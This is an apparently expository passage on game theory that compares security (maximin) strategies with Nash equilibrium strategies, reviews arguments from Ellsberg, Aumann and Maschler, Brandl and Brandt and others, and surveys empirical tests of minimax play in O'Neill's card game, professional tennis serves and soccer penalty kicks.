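The row player's equilibrium strategy equalises the column player's payoffs, so that the column player is willing to mix, but the row player's payoff can still be anywhere from 1/2 to 1. The column player's equilibrium strategy likewise guarantees only 1/3. The row player's security strategy instead equalises the row player's own payoffs. In a two-by-two zero-sum game without a saddle point, the same mix equalises both players' payoffs, because one player's payoffs are equal exactly when the other's are.

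If both players use security strategies, they again average 2/3 and 1/2. This isn't an equilibrium, because the column player tosses a fair coin and the row player could raise their average to 1 by always playing Top. So the same payoffs can come from equilibrium strategies that don't guarantee them or from security strategies that aren't an equilibrium. The next section considers which of the two strategies a rational player should choose.

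### How opposed the payoffs must be

In a strictly competitive game, where the players rank all the outcomes in opposite orders, any equilibrium in pure strategies is a pair of security strategies. This can fail with mixed strategies. Suppose the row player's payoffs in the running example are (3, 0) and (−1, 1), but the column player dreads the worst outcome and has payoffs of (−10, 0) and (1, −1). The players still rank the four outcomes in opposite orders.

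The row player's security strategy is still to play Top with probability 2/5, which guarantees 3/5. In equilibrium, however, the row player must make this more fearful column player indifferent between Left and Right, and so plays Top with probability 1/6. That strategy guarantees only −1/3, because the column player could choose Left.

The results about zero-sum games carry over to other games only if the players also rank all gambles between outcomes in opposite orders. Ilan Adler, Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 2009 that this happens only if rescaling one player's payoffs and adding a constant turns them into the negative of the other's, so the game is a zero-sum game in different units.

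Equilibrium and security strategies can differ because they depend on different comparisons. Whether an action is a best response depends on how a player's payoffs compare within a column, while a security strategy also depends on how they compare between columns. If we add to a player's payoffs an amount that depends only on the opponent's action, every best response and every equilibrium stays the same, but the security strategy may change. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) use this fact in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*.

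In the original running example, suppose an outsider pays the row player an extra 5 whenever the column player chooses Right, and the column player's payoffs stay the same. The row player's payoffs become (3, 5) for Top and (−1, 6) for Bottom. In equilibrium, the row player still plays Top with probability 2/5 and the column player still plays Left with probability 1/5, and the row player now averages 23/5. But the row player's security strategy is now to play Top every time, which guarantees only 3, so the payoffs differ as well as the strategies.

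### When equilibrium pays exactly the security level

Pruzhansky (2011), in *Some interesting properties of maximin strategies*, studies games with any number of players that have an equilibrium in which everyone uses all their actions. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for security and equilibrium strategies to have the same expected payoffs in these games. With two players, we can work out such a condition directly.

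1. The opponent's equilibrium mix makes all of the player's actions equally good. Call their common payoff *u*. Every strategy earns exactly *u* against that mix, so no strategy can guarantee more than *u*.
2. Suppose that a strategy guarantees *u*. It earns at least *u* against each of the opponent's actions and exactly *u* on average. The opponent uses every action with positive probability, so the strategy must earn exactly *u* against each of them.
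3. Conversely, suppose that a strategy earns the same amount against each of the opponent's actions. It earns that amount against the opponent's equilibrium mix too, so the amount must be *u*.

The player's security level therefore equals the equilibrium payoff exactly when the player has a mix that gives them the same payoff whichever action the opponent chooses. In Aumann and Maschler's game, both players have such a mix. In the game with the outsider's payments, the row player does not, because equal payoffs against Left and Right would require playing Top with probability 7/5.

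Adding actions can also easily break the agreement. Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, starts with a game similar to Aumann and Maschler's, in which the equilibrium payoffs and the security levels are both 3 for the row player and 4 for the column player. Each player then gets a third action, which gives the player who chooses it 0 and gives the opponent a tiny loss unless the opponent chooses it too. The third action becomes each player's security strategy, and both security levels fall to 0, because a security strategy guards against harm whether or not the opponent has any reason to do it. The old equilibrium still exists, with payoffs of 3 and 4, because a player who switched to the third action would get 0 instead.

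### When a pair of security strategies is an equilibrium

Hargreaves Heap and Seven give conditions that hold for any finite two-player game. They compare a player's security strategy with the strategy that minimises the opponent's best possible payoff. They call the second a minimax strategy, but we call it a punishing strategy to avoid confusion with the column player's security strategy in a zero-sum game. In a zero-sum game, a player's security and punishing strategies are the same, because minimising the opponent's best payoff is the same as maximising one's own worst payoff.

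They prove that the following two statements are equivalent:

- Every pair of security strategies is an equilibrium and pays each player exactly their security level.
- Every security strategy of each player is also a punishing strategy.

In Aumann and Maschler's game, the row player's punishing strategy is to play Top with probability 1/2, which holds the column player to an expected payoff of 1/2. The row player's security strategy plays Top with probability 1/3, so the condition fails. The punishing strategies are the equilibrium strategies. This fits another of Aumann and Maschler's results, that an equilibrium gives a player exactly their security level if and only if the opponent's equilibrium strategy is a punishing one.

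Some well-known non-zero-sum games show how the condition works. In each, both players have the same two actions and the same security level.

| Game | Top row | Bottom row | Security level | Payoffs if both use security strategies | Is that pair an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | (3, 3), (0, 4) | (4, 0), (1, 1) | 1 | 1, 1 | Yes, the only one |
| Stag hunt | (4, 4), (1, 3) | (3, 1), (2, 2) | 2 | 2, 2 | Yes, but another pays 4, 4 |
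| Harmony | (4, 4), (3, 2) | (2, 3), (1, 1) | 3 | 4, 4 | Yes, the only one |
| Chicken | (0, 0), (4, 1) | (1, 4), (2, 2) | 1 | 2, 2 | No |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, each player's second action is both their security strategy and the punishing strategy, so the condition holds. Other equilibria can still have higher payoffs, as in the stag hunt.

In the harmony game, the security strategies form an equilibrium, but the condition fails because the equilibrium gives more than the security level. The row player's payoff would drop from 4 to 3 if the column player switched to Right. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that when an equilibrium of security strategies gives exactly the security levels, neither player can raise their own payoff or lower the other's by switching. Such a pair of strategies is a saddle point of both players' payoffs.

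In chicken, each player's security strategy is the second action and the punishing strategy is the first. If both use their security strategies, each gets 2, but either could get 4 by switching alone. Both still do better than in the mixed equilibrium, which pays 4/3 each. In a zero-sum game, one pair of strategies can't be better than another for both players, because one player gains only if the other loses.

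To see how often security strategies and equilibrium agree, Hargreaves Heap and Seven list all symmetric games with three actions per player in which a player's nine payoffs are the numbers 1 to 9 in some order. There are 60,480 such games, not counting those that differ only in the labels of the actions. A third of them have exactly one equilibrium in pure strategies. In 72.72% of that third, the players' pure security strategies are the equilibrium. In 23.42%, the equilibrium gives both players a higher payoff than their security strategies do, and in the remaining 3.86% it gives both a lower one. The count weights every ordering of the payoffs equally and ignores mixed strategies, so it doesn't measure how often the two agree in the games people actually face.

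## Should a player settle for a security strategy?

In the running example, a column player who doesn't think about the game might pick Left and Right equally often. Against that opponent, a row player who always plays Top averages 3/2, while the mixed security strategy, which plays Top with probability 2/5, averages 3/5. But always playing Top guarantees only 0, because an opponent who expects it will choose Right.

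| Opponent's probability of Left | Always Top | Always Bottom | Security mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3/5 |
| 1/10 | 3/10 | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| 1/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| 1/2 | 3/2 | 0 | 3/5 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 3/5 |

In every line of the table except the third, one of the two pure strategies beats the mix, and in the third line all three strategies do equally well. So a row player who knew which line applied would never need to randomise. Choosing the mix is justified only if the player doesn't know which line applies or has some special reason to expect the third.

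### The case for security

The question may hardly have arisen for von Neumann. Giocoli (2006), in *Do prudent agents play lotteries?*, argues that "rational behavior" in von Neumann's book with Morgenstern meant following the minimax criterion. Readers who don't accept that definition need another reason to settle for a security strategy.

The simplest argument for settling is that a security strategy guarantees an average payoff. The security mix averages 3/5 against a beginner, an expert, or someone who has discovered the row player's probabilities, so the row player doesn't have to guess how the opponent will play. In the 1950s the American armed forces told commanders to plan around what an enemy could do rather than what they thought the enemy would do. If a battle is a zero-sum game, this amounts to choosing a security strategy.

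The argument still holds for pure security strategies when there is a gap, but the guarantee is smaller. So it is a reason to play Top only for a row player who can't randomise in secret, or who can rank the outcomes but can't assign them utilities.

Outside a model, even the worst case may be hard to identify. *On the Practical Uselessness of Minimax Prescriptions* points out that in a real game of poker an angry opponent may shoot us, and that we can always think of something worse. A model can reasonably leave out events that are too unlikely to matter, but this relies on a judgement about probabilities, which the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary.

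Von Neumann and Morgenstern also argued that if there were a complete and convincing theory of how to play, the opponent could learn it, so a player following it should expect the opponent to know their strategy. A security strategy is the best one to use against such an opponent. If the theory recommends the mixed security strategies, both players can follow it openly, and neither gains by departing from it.

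The running example has no saddle point, so any recommended pair of pure strategies would give at least one player a reason to switch. No such theory is therefore possible with pure strategies, and the argument supports Top only if the column player actually sees the row player's choice.

*Justifying optimal play via consistency* (Brandl and Brandt, 2019) quotes the economist Michael Bacharach's 1987 objection that players lack convincing reasons to assume that the opponent sees their choice. The argument also assumes that a single correct theory exists and that the opponent has learned it. Even then, the opponent knows only what the theory recommends, not whether this row player is following it.

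A third argument relies on the opponent's rationality. *Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games* sets it out in steps, which for the running example are:

1. The column player can hold the average payment to 3/5 by playing Left with probability 1/5.
2. A rational column player who correctly expected to pay more than 3/5 would switch to that mix.
3. So a row player can't expect more than 3/5 if they are sure that the column player is rational and will predict the average payment correctly, whatever the row player does.
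4. The security mix guarantees 3/5, so no other strategy is better.

The third step relies on the strong assumption that the column player will predict the payment correctly even if the row player secretly switches to always playing Top. The conclusion is also weaker than it looks because, as the post notes, a row player who is sure of getting 3/5 from Top has no reason to prefer the mix.

If we allow only pure strategies, the argument fails at the fourth step, because the gap between the lower and upper values allows Bottom to do better than Top, as it does against Right. Only equality of the two values rules out such cases.

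### Ellsberg's reluctant duelist

Daniel Ellsberg attacked the advice to play a security strategy in *Theory of the Reluctant Duelist* (1956). He thought that such strategies were often too defensive, and that they suited only someone forced to play who wanted "to come out with as little loss as possible". According to a comment signed by Vernon Smith under *On the Practical Uselessness of Minimax Prescriptions*, Ellsberg's title came from a conversation with a game theorist. Ellsberg asked why a player who can guarantee only zero should not do so by staying out, and the game theorist answered that players sometimes have no choice.

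Security strategies pose a serious problem for a player who is free to stay out. The security mix in rock, paper, scissors averages 0 against every opponent, the same as not playing. Someone who plays for money by choice must either enjoy the game or expect to win. Expecting to win means expecting the opponent to make mistakes, and the security mix doesn't profit from any mistake in this game. The problem is smaller in the running example, where the row player can expect 3/5 by entering and playing safely.

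Casselman defends saddle points in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, writing that it is "hard to fault the logic". But his example has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), so the top row is better against both columns, and the row player should choose it whatever they think of the opponent. Ellsberg's objection matters in games where no row dominates, such as the earlier game with Middle and Centre.

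The payoffs are utilities, which already include any dislike of risk. A row player who uses the security mix is therefore declining to rely on an opinion about the opponent, not avoiding gambles in general. This is sensible if the opinion is poor, but it can give up expected payoff if the opinion is good.

### Acting on beliefs about the opponent

Kadane and Larkey (1983), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, treat a probability as a measure of a person's degree of belief. On this view, the row player in the running example should estimate how likely the column player is to choose Left, then play Top if the probability is above 1/5 and Bottom if it is below. The same reasoning applies whether or not the game is zero-sum, so Kadane and Larkey consider that distinction unimportant. They think it matters more whether the game is repeated, partly because earlier rounds provide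 evidence about the opponent.

John Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this approach throws away the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that even when players don't expect complete rationality, the theory can help them form reasonable expectations.

Knowing that the opponent is rational can change a player's choice. In a game with rows Top (4, 0) and Bottom (2, 1), a row player who considers the two columns equally likely will choose Top, which wins 2 on average, rather than Bottom, which wins 3/2. But the column player loses less with Right than with Left in both rows. A row player who takes the opponent's rationality into account will expect Right and choose Bottom, which wins 1 where Top would win 0.

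In the running example, however, each column is a best response to one of the rows, so the opponent's rationality does not rule out any column. To conclude that Left has a probability of 1/5, the row player needs stronger assumptions, such as the common prior in Aumann and Dreze's result, discussed at the start, or mutual knowledge of beliefs. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger proved in 1995 that if two players know the payoffs, each other's rationality and each other's beliefs, those beliefs form a Nash equilibrium.

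These assumptions may be reasonable for two experts who have studied the same game, but much less so for strangers. They also imply only that the row player should expect 3/5 from any strategy, which is no reason to choose the security mix.

### How much to risk

A row player can also depart only partly from the security mix. Playing Top with probability *p*, where *p* is at least 2/5, guarantees an expected payoff of 1 − *p* and averages 3*p*/2 against an opponent who chooses each column equally often.

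| Probability of Top | Average against even choices | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 2/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| 3/5 | 9/10 | 2/5 |
| 4/5 | 6/5 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 3/2 | 0 |

Each step down the table raises the average by 3/10 and lowers the guarantee by 1/5. Suppose the row player thinks that the opponent chooses evenly with probability *s*, and otherwise knows *p* and plays the best response to it. The expected payoff is then 3*sp*/2 + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*), which rises with *p* if *s* is more than 2/5 and falls if it is less. So the row player should always play Top if *s* is above 2/5 and use the security mix if it is below. A player with these beliefs never gains by choosing a mix in between, but one who wants a guarantee of at least 1/5 can play Top with probability 4/5.

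In repeated play, an opponent may be faking weakness. While the row player uses the security mix, the column player loses 3/5 per round on average whatever they choose, so they can choose evenly for a hundred rounds without increasing their expected loss. If the row player then starts to play Top every time, the column player can switch to Right and lose nothing. The row player therefore needs some reason to think the weakness is real, such as knowing that the opponent is a simple machine, before abandoning the security mix.

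A player who uses a security strategy does gain from some of the opponent's mistakes. In the card game from the first section, a column player who guesses in the order 1, 2, 3 loses 1/5 more than necessary against the row player's security mix, and the row player gains this without having to notice the mistake. But a security strategy gains from mistakes only if the opponent chooses actions that are not best responses to it. In the running example, both of the column player's actions are best responses to the row player's mix, so the row player gains nothing from the column player's mistakes.

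If a player has several security strategies, some may gain more than others from an opponent's mistakes. For example, the rows (0, 5) and (0, 1) both guarantee at least 0, but (0, 5) pays more if the opponent plays the second column.

### Why toss the coin?

Both rows earn 3/5 against an equilibrium opponent, so the only reason to randomise is to guard against opponents who play differently. A row player who always picked the same row would be safe only as long as the opponent didn't find out.

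If the opponent isn't trying to predict the row player's choice, perhaps because they don't know the payoffs, the row player doesn't need to randomise to keep it secret. The security strategy's guarantee still holds, but it protects against a danger that the row player may think is unlikely.

Another difficulty arises after the draw. Suppose the row player draws a card to choose a row, and the result is Bottom. The worst case from playing Bottom is −1, while the worst case from playing Top is 0, so a player who cares only about the worst case would ignore the card. But a player who always does this always plays Top, which guarantees only 0. To get the 3/5, the player has to follow the card even when they dislike the result, or have someone else draw it and submit the move for them.

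Another option is to interpret the probabilities as beliefs, as is standard in the study of what players know about each other. The row player then chooses a row for reasons of their own, without randomizing, and 2/5 is the probability that the column player assigns to Top. This avoids having to explain why a player should randomize, but a player can't use the probability as advice, because it describes only the opponent's belief.

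### Games played in stages

The difficulty with the card also affects games in which players receive information partway through. In *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1972), Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler accepted that the minimax solution is intuitively satisfactory for a game given as a matrix, but doubted that it is for a game given by its rules, even when the players have perfect recall. Davis wrote in *Some Further Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1974) that people had long considered these questions settled.

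Adding a stage to the running example shows how the doubt arises. A fair coin toss determines which of two games the players play, and only the row player sees the result before choosing. On heads, they play the running example. On tails, the column player pays 0 for choosing Left and 4 for choosing Right, whatever the row player does.

| Row player's plan for heads | Average against Left | Average against Right | Guarantee before the toss | Guarantee after heads |
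|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Top | 3/2 | 2 | 3/2 | 0 |
| Top with probability 2/5 | 3/10 | 23/10 | 3/10 | 3/5 |

Before the toss, the security strategy is to play Top on heads. If the column player then chose Right, the payment would be 0 on heads and 4 on tails, so the column player's best reply is Left, with an average payment of 3/2. The column player can keep the average payment to at most 3/2 by always choosing Left, so the value of the game is 3/2.

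Suppose the coin lands heads. The row player knows that the 4 is no longer available to make up for a bad result. If they recalculate their guarantee, Top guarantees only 0 and the old mix guarantees 3/5. The plan that was secure at the start is no longer secure, and a row player who maximises the guarantee at each stage will abandon it. But a player who will abandon it has a guarantee of only 3/10 before the toss.

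There are two arguments for keeping the original plan. The first is that a player should choose a plan once and carry it out, because revising it destroys the guarantee that made it attractive. This requires a player who has seen heads to care about an average that includes tails, which they know didn't happen. The second is that the column player hasn't seen the coin and, if rational, will choose Left to avoid paying 4, so the row player should expect to win 3 with Top.

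The second reply is persuasive if the opponent is competent, but it relies on a belief about the opponent. In a matrix game, the guarantee and the assumption of a rational opponent support the same strategy, so a player doesn't have to choose between them. After heads in this game, the mix has the better guarantee, but Top is the better choice if the player trusts the opponent to be rational.

### Deriving the value from axioms

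Another way to defend security strategies is to derive them from general principles that a sceptic might accept. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took this approach to individual choices between gambles, and their axioms imply that a person maximises expected utility. But Edward McClennen pointed out in 1976 that those axioms don't imply that the person should value a zero-sum game at its minimax value.

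Hart, Modica and Schmeidler (1994), in *A Neo2 Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, add an axiom to fill this gap. They consider a row player who has preferences between tables of outcomes. Several of their axioms are standard, such as that the preferences are complete and consistent and that better outcomes in every cell make a better table. A weak independence axiom requires that a preference between two tables survives if we mix both with the same sure result. The new axiom has two parts:

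- Replacing two columns with copies of their weighted average never makes the row player worse off.
- Replacing two rows with copies of their weighted average never makes the row player better off.

The first change reduces the column player's freedom and the second reduces the row player's. In the running example, averaging the columns with weights of 1/5 for Left and 4/5 for Right makes every number 3/5, so the original game is worth at most 3/5 to the row player. Averaging the rows with weights of 2/5 for Top and 3/5 for Bottom also makes every number 3/5, so the original game is worth at least 3/5, and therefore exactly 3/5. Hart and colleagues prove that in general the axioms hold exactly when the player ranks tables by their value.

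A sceptic who thinks the opponent is equally likely to choose either column will reject the first part of the new axiom. As the row player, the sceptic would play Top and value the running example at 3/2. Replacing the columns with their average, weighted 1/5 and 4/5, would reduce that value to 3/5, so the sceptic would be worse off if the opponent had no choice. The axiom therefore requires the player to treat the opponent's freedom to choose as a threat in every game, which is what the sceptic disputes.

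The axioms also don't determine how a player should play. A player could value the game at 3/5 and then always choose Top, believing that the opponent is using the equilibrium mix. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that they have justified the value but have "not proved that 'rationality' implies playing maxmin strategies".

### Deriving the strategies

In 2019, Brandl and Brandt considered rules that recommend at least one strategy to each player in every finite zero-sum game, with the same rule applying to both players. They proved that any such rule satisfying three axioms recommends only mixed security strategies.

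- **Consequentialism.** If two actions always have the same payoffs, it doesn't matter how a player divides probability between them. Adding a duplicate of an action, for either player, changes nothing else.
- **Consistency.** Suppose that the rule recommends the same pair of strategies in two games, and that a coin toss will decide which of the two they are playing. Then the rule should recommend that pair before the toss as well.
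- **Rationality.** A player never plays an action with certainty if another action is better against everything the opponent can do.

These axioms rule out pure security strategies in the running example. Suppose that a rule recommended Top and Right.

1. Give the column player six identical copies of Right. By consequentialism, the rule still recommends Top to the row player, and it allows the column player to put all their probability on the first copy.
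2. Set the first copy aside. The other six columns are Left and five copies of Right. Rearranging them makes no difference to either recommendation.
3. Let a fair die decide which of those six positions contains Left. By consistency, the players should still choose Top and the first copy of Right before they see the die.

The expected payoffs before the roll are:

| | First copy of Right | Each of the other six columns |
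|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 2/3 |

Bottom is now better than Top in every column, so recommending Top violates the rationality axiom. Brandl and Brandt's proof reduces every other case where the recommended strategy isn't a security strategy to a two-by-two game like this one.

The rationality axiom is hard to reject, but a sceptic can resist the other two. A row player who always assumes that each column is equally likely violates consequentialism. In a game with rows (0, 2) and (3, 0), this player chooses the second row. If we duplicate the right-hand column, they switch to the first, because they now treat its payoffs as twice as likely as the left-hand column's. The switch looks foolish if the column player thinks about payoffs, but it is right if the column player picks a column label at random, because the duplicate then changes the odds.

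Consistency applies only when both players' recommended strategies are the same in the two games. Brandl and Brandt show that no rule could satisfy all three axioms under a simpler version that required this only of the row player. Suppose one game has rows (0, 4) and (2, 0), and another has rows (4, 0) and (0, 2). In both games, the row player's security mix gives the first row a probability of 1/3. If a fair coin decides between the games, the average payoffs are (2, 2) and (1, 1), so the row player should always choose the first row. Requiring both players' strategies to match avoids this contradiction because the column player's mixes in the two games differ.

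The axioms therefore describe how both players should play. The theorem shows that a player who accepts them and expects the opponent to do the same should use a security strategy. It doesn't give a reason to use one against an opponent known to follow a different rule.

Outside zero-sum games, the same axioms favour equilibrium over security. In Aumann and Maschler's two-by-two game from the previous section, each player's security mix stays the same if we swap the columns. If a fair coin decides whether to swap them, the row player's expected payoff is 1 from Top and 1/2 from Bottom in either column, so a row player who still mixes lowers their expected payoff. The guarantee is still a reason to prefer the security mix in the original game, but a theory that recommended it to both players would violate consistency.

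### Which actions, but not how often

The latest of these results assumes less about what the players know. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, drop the assumption that each player knows the other is rational, and ask only which actions are plausible. They require a set of plausible actions for each player in the full game and in every smaller game made by removing actions. Two conditions apply:

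- **Rationality.** All of a player's plausible actions are best responses to one and the same belief about the opponent.
- **Inheritance.** If we discard some implausible actions, the plausible ones remain plausible.

We can apply them to the running example. Suppose that only Top and Right were plausible. We could then discard Left, and Top would have to remain plausible. But against Right, Bottom yields 1 and Top yields 0, so Top isn't a best response to any remaining action. Every other selection that leaves out an action fails in the same way, so all four actions must be plausible.

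Brandl and Brandt prove that the plausible actions are exactly those that the players use with positive probability in equilibrium, except in zero-sum games whose payoffs happen to coincide in special ways. Again, a pure security strategy can't be the only plausible action if there is a gap.

The conditions are a little stronger than ordinary rationality. They require a single belief to support all of a player's plausible actions, whereas the reasoning in the first section, where Top was a best response to Left and Bottom to Right, allowed a different belief for each action. To accept inheritance, the sceptic must agree that judgements about plausibility don't depend on the presence of actions that nobody considers plausible, and that both players understand this. A row player who assumes every column is equally likely would reject inheritance, since removing any column, plausible or not,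 changes the probabilities of the others.

The result does not specify how often to play each action. In the running example, it gives no reason to play Top 2/5 of the time rather than 9/10, so a row player who plays Top more often against a weak opponent violates neither condition. It does limit exploitation in games where the equilibrium excludes some actions.

An example from Brandl and Brandt's earlier paper adds anti-rock, anti-paper and anti-scissors to rock, paper, scissors. Each new action beats the action it is named after and loses to the other two ordinary actions. The new actions beat each other in the reverse of the usual order, so anti-rock beats anti-paper. The security strategy is to play rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each. A version of the 2026 result for symmetric games implies that only those three actions are plausible. Yet anti-rock wins every time against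 someone who alternates between rock and anti-paper. Against that opponent, rock is the best of the three plausible actions, with an average payoff of 1/2, and the security strategy averages 1/6.

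## Do people play their security strategies?

Suppose that two people play the running example a hundred times and both use their mixed security strategies. Their choices should then pass three tests:

1. The row player chooses Top in about 40 rounds, and the column player chooses Left in about 20.
2. Every action a player uses does equally well on average. The row player gets about 3/5 per round from Top and about 3/5 from Bottom.
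3. Earlier rounds are no help in predicting the next one.

The second test checks the opponent's play. If the row player does better with Top than with Bottom, then, luck aside, the column player must be choosing Left more than a fifth of the time. Researchers can therefore apply the test even when they can't see the column player's choices and don't know the payoffs.

These tests can't be used to distinguish security play from equilibrium play, because in a finite zero-sum game the mixed security strategies are the equilibrium strategies. Players who pass might be cautious or might have learned to predict each other, and a failure is evidence against both explanations. Separating the explanations requires a game like Aumann and Maschler's, where the security and equilibrium strategies differ. All the studies below use zero-sum games.

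The results depend on the test's significance level, which is conventionally 5%. At that level, the test wrongly fails about one in twenty players who follow the theory.

### O'Neill's card game

Laboratory tests of mixed strategies began in the 1950s but went so badly that they had almost stopped by the mid-1960s, Barry O'Neill later recalled. O'Neill revived them in 1987 with a simple card game. Each player holds an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and both show a card at the same time. The row player wins if both show jokers, or if they show different cards and neither is a joker. Otherwise, the column player wins. Because a player can only win or lose, the security strategy is the same whatever the player's attitude to risk, as long as the player prefers winning.

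For both players, that strategy is to show the joker with probability 2/5 and each number card with probability 1/5. The row player then wins 2/5 of the time with any card, because a joker wins when the column player also shows one, and a number card wins against either of the other two number cards.

O'Neill had 25 pairs of people play 105 rounds each, always against the same opponent, and the winner of each round got a nickel. As a group, the players came close to the theory's predictions. Figures for each player in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) imply that the row players showed the joker 36% of the time and the column players 43%, compared with a predicted 40%.

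Individual players were much further off. Their use of the joker ranged from 16% to 72%. Fourteen of the 50 fell outside the range from 30% to 50%, compared with about two expected from independent draws. Walker and Wooders tested whether each person won equally often with the joker and with the other cards, and 10 of the 50 failed at the 5% level, four times as many as expected by chance. Fifteen failed a test for patterns over time, and 13 of those 15 had switched between the joker and the number cards too often.

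Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, had already found strong patterns over time in the same data. Several players' choices depended on what their opponents had done earlier. Brown and Rosenthal took this as evidence that the players didn't believe their opponents were playing minimax, since studying past moves gains nothing against an opponent who draws independently each time. They also found no sign that players moved towards minimax play with experience.

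Low stakes, such as a nickel prize, don't seem to be the main problem. Mookherjee and Sopher (1997) note that raising the payoffs made little difference in some of the later experiments, and suggest that the difficulty of the task matters more than a lack of motivation. Players may also know the right probabilities but be bad at producing random sequences. Shachat tested this in *Mixed strategy play and the minimax hypothesis* (2002) by having people playing O'Neill's game state their mixtures directly. Their choices still didn't match the minimax strategy, so poor randomising can't be the whole explanation.

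### Tennis serves

People who have spent their lives on a game might do better than students who have just learned one. A tennis serve is a convenient case because the server aims nearly every first serve to one side of the receiver or the other, and the receiver has to guess which. Walker and Wooders model each point as a two-by-two game. Their example uses invented numbers that resemble the real data, and each entry is the server's chance of winning the point:

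| | Receiver expects left | Receiver expects right |
|---|---|---|
| **Serve left** | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| **Serve right** | 0.73 | 0.49 |

The game has no saddle point, by the two-by-two rule. The receiver's security strategy is to expect left two-thirds of the time, which gives the server a 65% chance of winning with either serve. In a real match, nobody can observe the receiver's guesses or the four probabilities. But we can see where each serve goes and who wins the point, so we can run the second and third tests.

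Walker and Wooders collected 3,026 first serves from ten important men's tennis matches. They treated each match as four separate games, one for each player serving from the right side of the court (the deuce court) and one for each serving from the left (the ad court). The server's success with left and right serves differed significantly at the 5% level in only 1 of the 40 games, when chance alone would produce about two. In that game, Pete Sampras serving to Andre Agassi from the deuce court in 1995, Sampras won 61% of the points after serving left and 85% after serving right, which might mean that Agassi was guarding the left too closely.

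The servers did less well on the third test. Like O'Neill's players, they switched sides too often, though not by as much.

With data from forty games, Walker and Wooders's test can reveal only large mistakes. If the receivers in the example expected left half the time instead of two-thirds, the test would detect the mistake 58% of the time. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) calculate in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* that if the receivers expected left 60% of the time, the test would detect it only 8.5% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate.

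Gauriot and colleagues used ball-tracking records of 465,262 serves in more than 3,000 professional matches. They needed a new test, because the old one wrongly rejects the theory when the data cover thousands of games with few serves in each. If receivers expected left 65% of the time instead of two-thirds, the new test would detect it in 85% of cases. The test involves a random draw and can give a different answer each time, so they ran it 10,000 times on the same data.

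| First serves | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Number of serves | 226,298 | 110,886 |
| Points won from the deuce court, serving left / right | 65.0% / 64.7% | 57.9% / 56.6% |
| Points won from the ad court, serving left / right | 63.9% / 63.8% | 56.6% / 56.0% |
| Runs of the test that reject equal success at the 5% level | 0.01% | 44.73% |
| Chance that a serve to the right follows a serve to the right | 42% | 34% |

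The last row is for a server who serves equally often to each side overall, so independent draws would give 50%.

The men's results fit the prediction of equal success about as well as any data could. The women's results fit less closely, but still much better than those of O'Neill's players, which fail the same test in every run.

Skill explains part of the difference. When Gauriot and colleagues divided the women's matches by the receiver's ranking, servers' success was equal against receivers in the top half and clearly unequal against the rest. Among men, it was equal against both groups. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men who can be fooled on the return don't last at this level, because men's serves are faster and win more points outright.

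Ranking also matters for the third test, but only among men. I calculate from their estimates that a man who has just served right will serve right again about 49% of the time if he is ranked first in the world, and about 37% of the time if he is ranked 128th. The best men are therefore close to unpredictable by this measure. Other studies disagree about how common such patterns are. *Predicting Tennis Serve Directions with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one study found no significant dependence between serves and that another found more of it in some top men than in others.

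### Does the last serve change the next one?

The patterns look like mistakes only if earlier serves don't affect a player's chances on the current one. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) argue that they do, because a player may serve or return better after a recent serve to the same place, an effect they call muscle memory. If it exists, even perfect players might show patterns over time, but for any given score and recent serves, each direction should still give the server the same chance of winning.

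They tested this on crowdsourced records of professional matches, counting serves at the receiver's body as a third direction. For each pair of players, they estimated how often each kind of serve succeeds in each situation. They then worked backwards from the end of a service game (the run of points one player serves) to find the server's best choice at every stage. The server's play was inconsistent with equilibrium in all 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface they examined.

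The estimated gains from better serving are large. Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic would rise from 71% to 91.5%. The average improvement over all 99 combinations is 26%, and it is smaller for the servers who already win most often. Small advantages add up quickly under tennis scoring, so a server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62.3% of service games instead of 50%.

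These figures assume that the receiver doesn't react. The best serving plans are pure strategies, which a receiver would eventually learn. Anderson and colleagues advise players not to adopt these plans and haven't tried them in real matches. So I take the figures as evidence that receivers leave openings, not as a forecast of how often Nadal could win.

The two large studies can both be right. Gauriot and colleagues compare a server's overall success on the left and on the right. Anderson and colleagues compare the directions separately in each situation, and find that the inequalities become visible when they allow for muscle memory. A receiver could therefore leave the server with equal success on both sides overall while guarding one side too closely after certain serves.

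### Penalty kicks

In soccer penalty kicks, too, both sides choose at almost the same moment. In 2002, Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose studied 459 kicks from the French and Italian leagues. As their model predicts, kickers aimed at the centre more often than goalkeepers stayed there. There was weaker evidence for the prediction that a kicker scores equally often in each direction he chooses. According to Gauriot and colleagues, equal scoring was rejected at the 10% level for 5 of the 27 kickers with at least five kicks, when chance would produce 2.7 rejections.

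Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, analyzed 1,417 penalty kicks, concentrating on 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each taken part in at least 30. Only two of the kickers had success rates that differed significantly between the two sides at the 5% level, and the players' choices showed no pattern over time.

However, kickers usually face a different goalkeeper each time, and the right probabilities depend on both players. A kicker's record therefore combines many different games, whereas a tennis match includes dozens of serves between the same two people.

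### Do professionals bring the skill into the laboratory?

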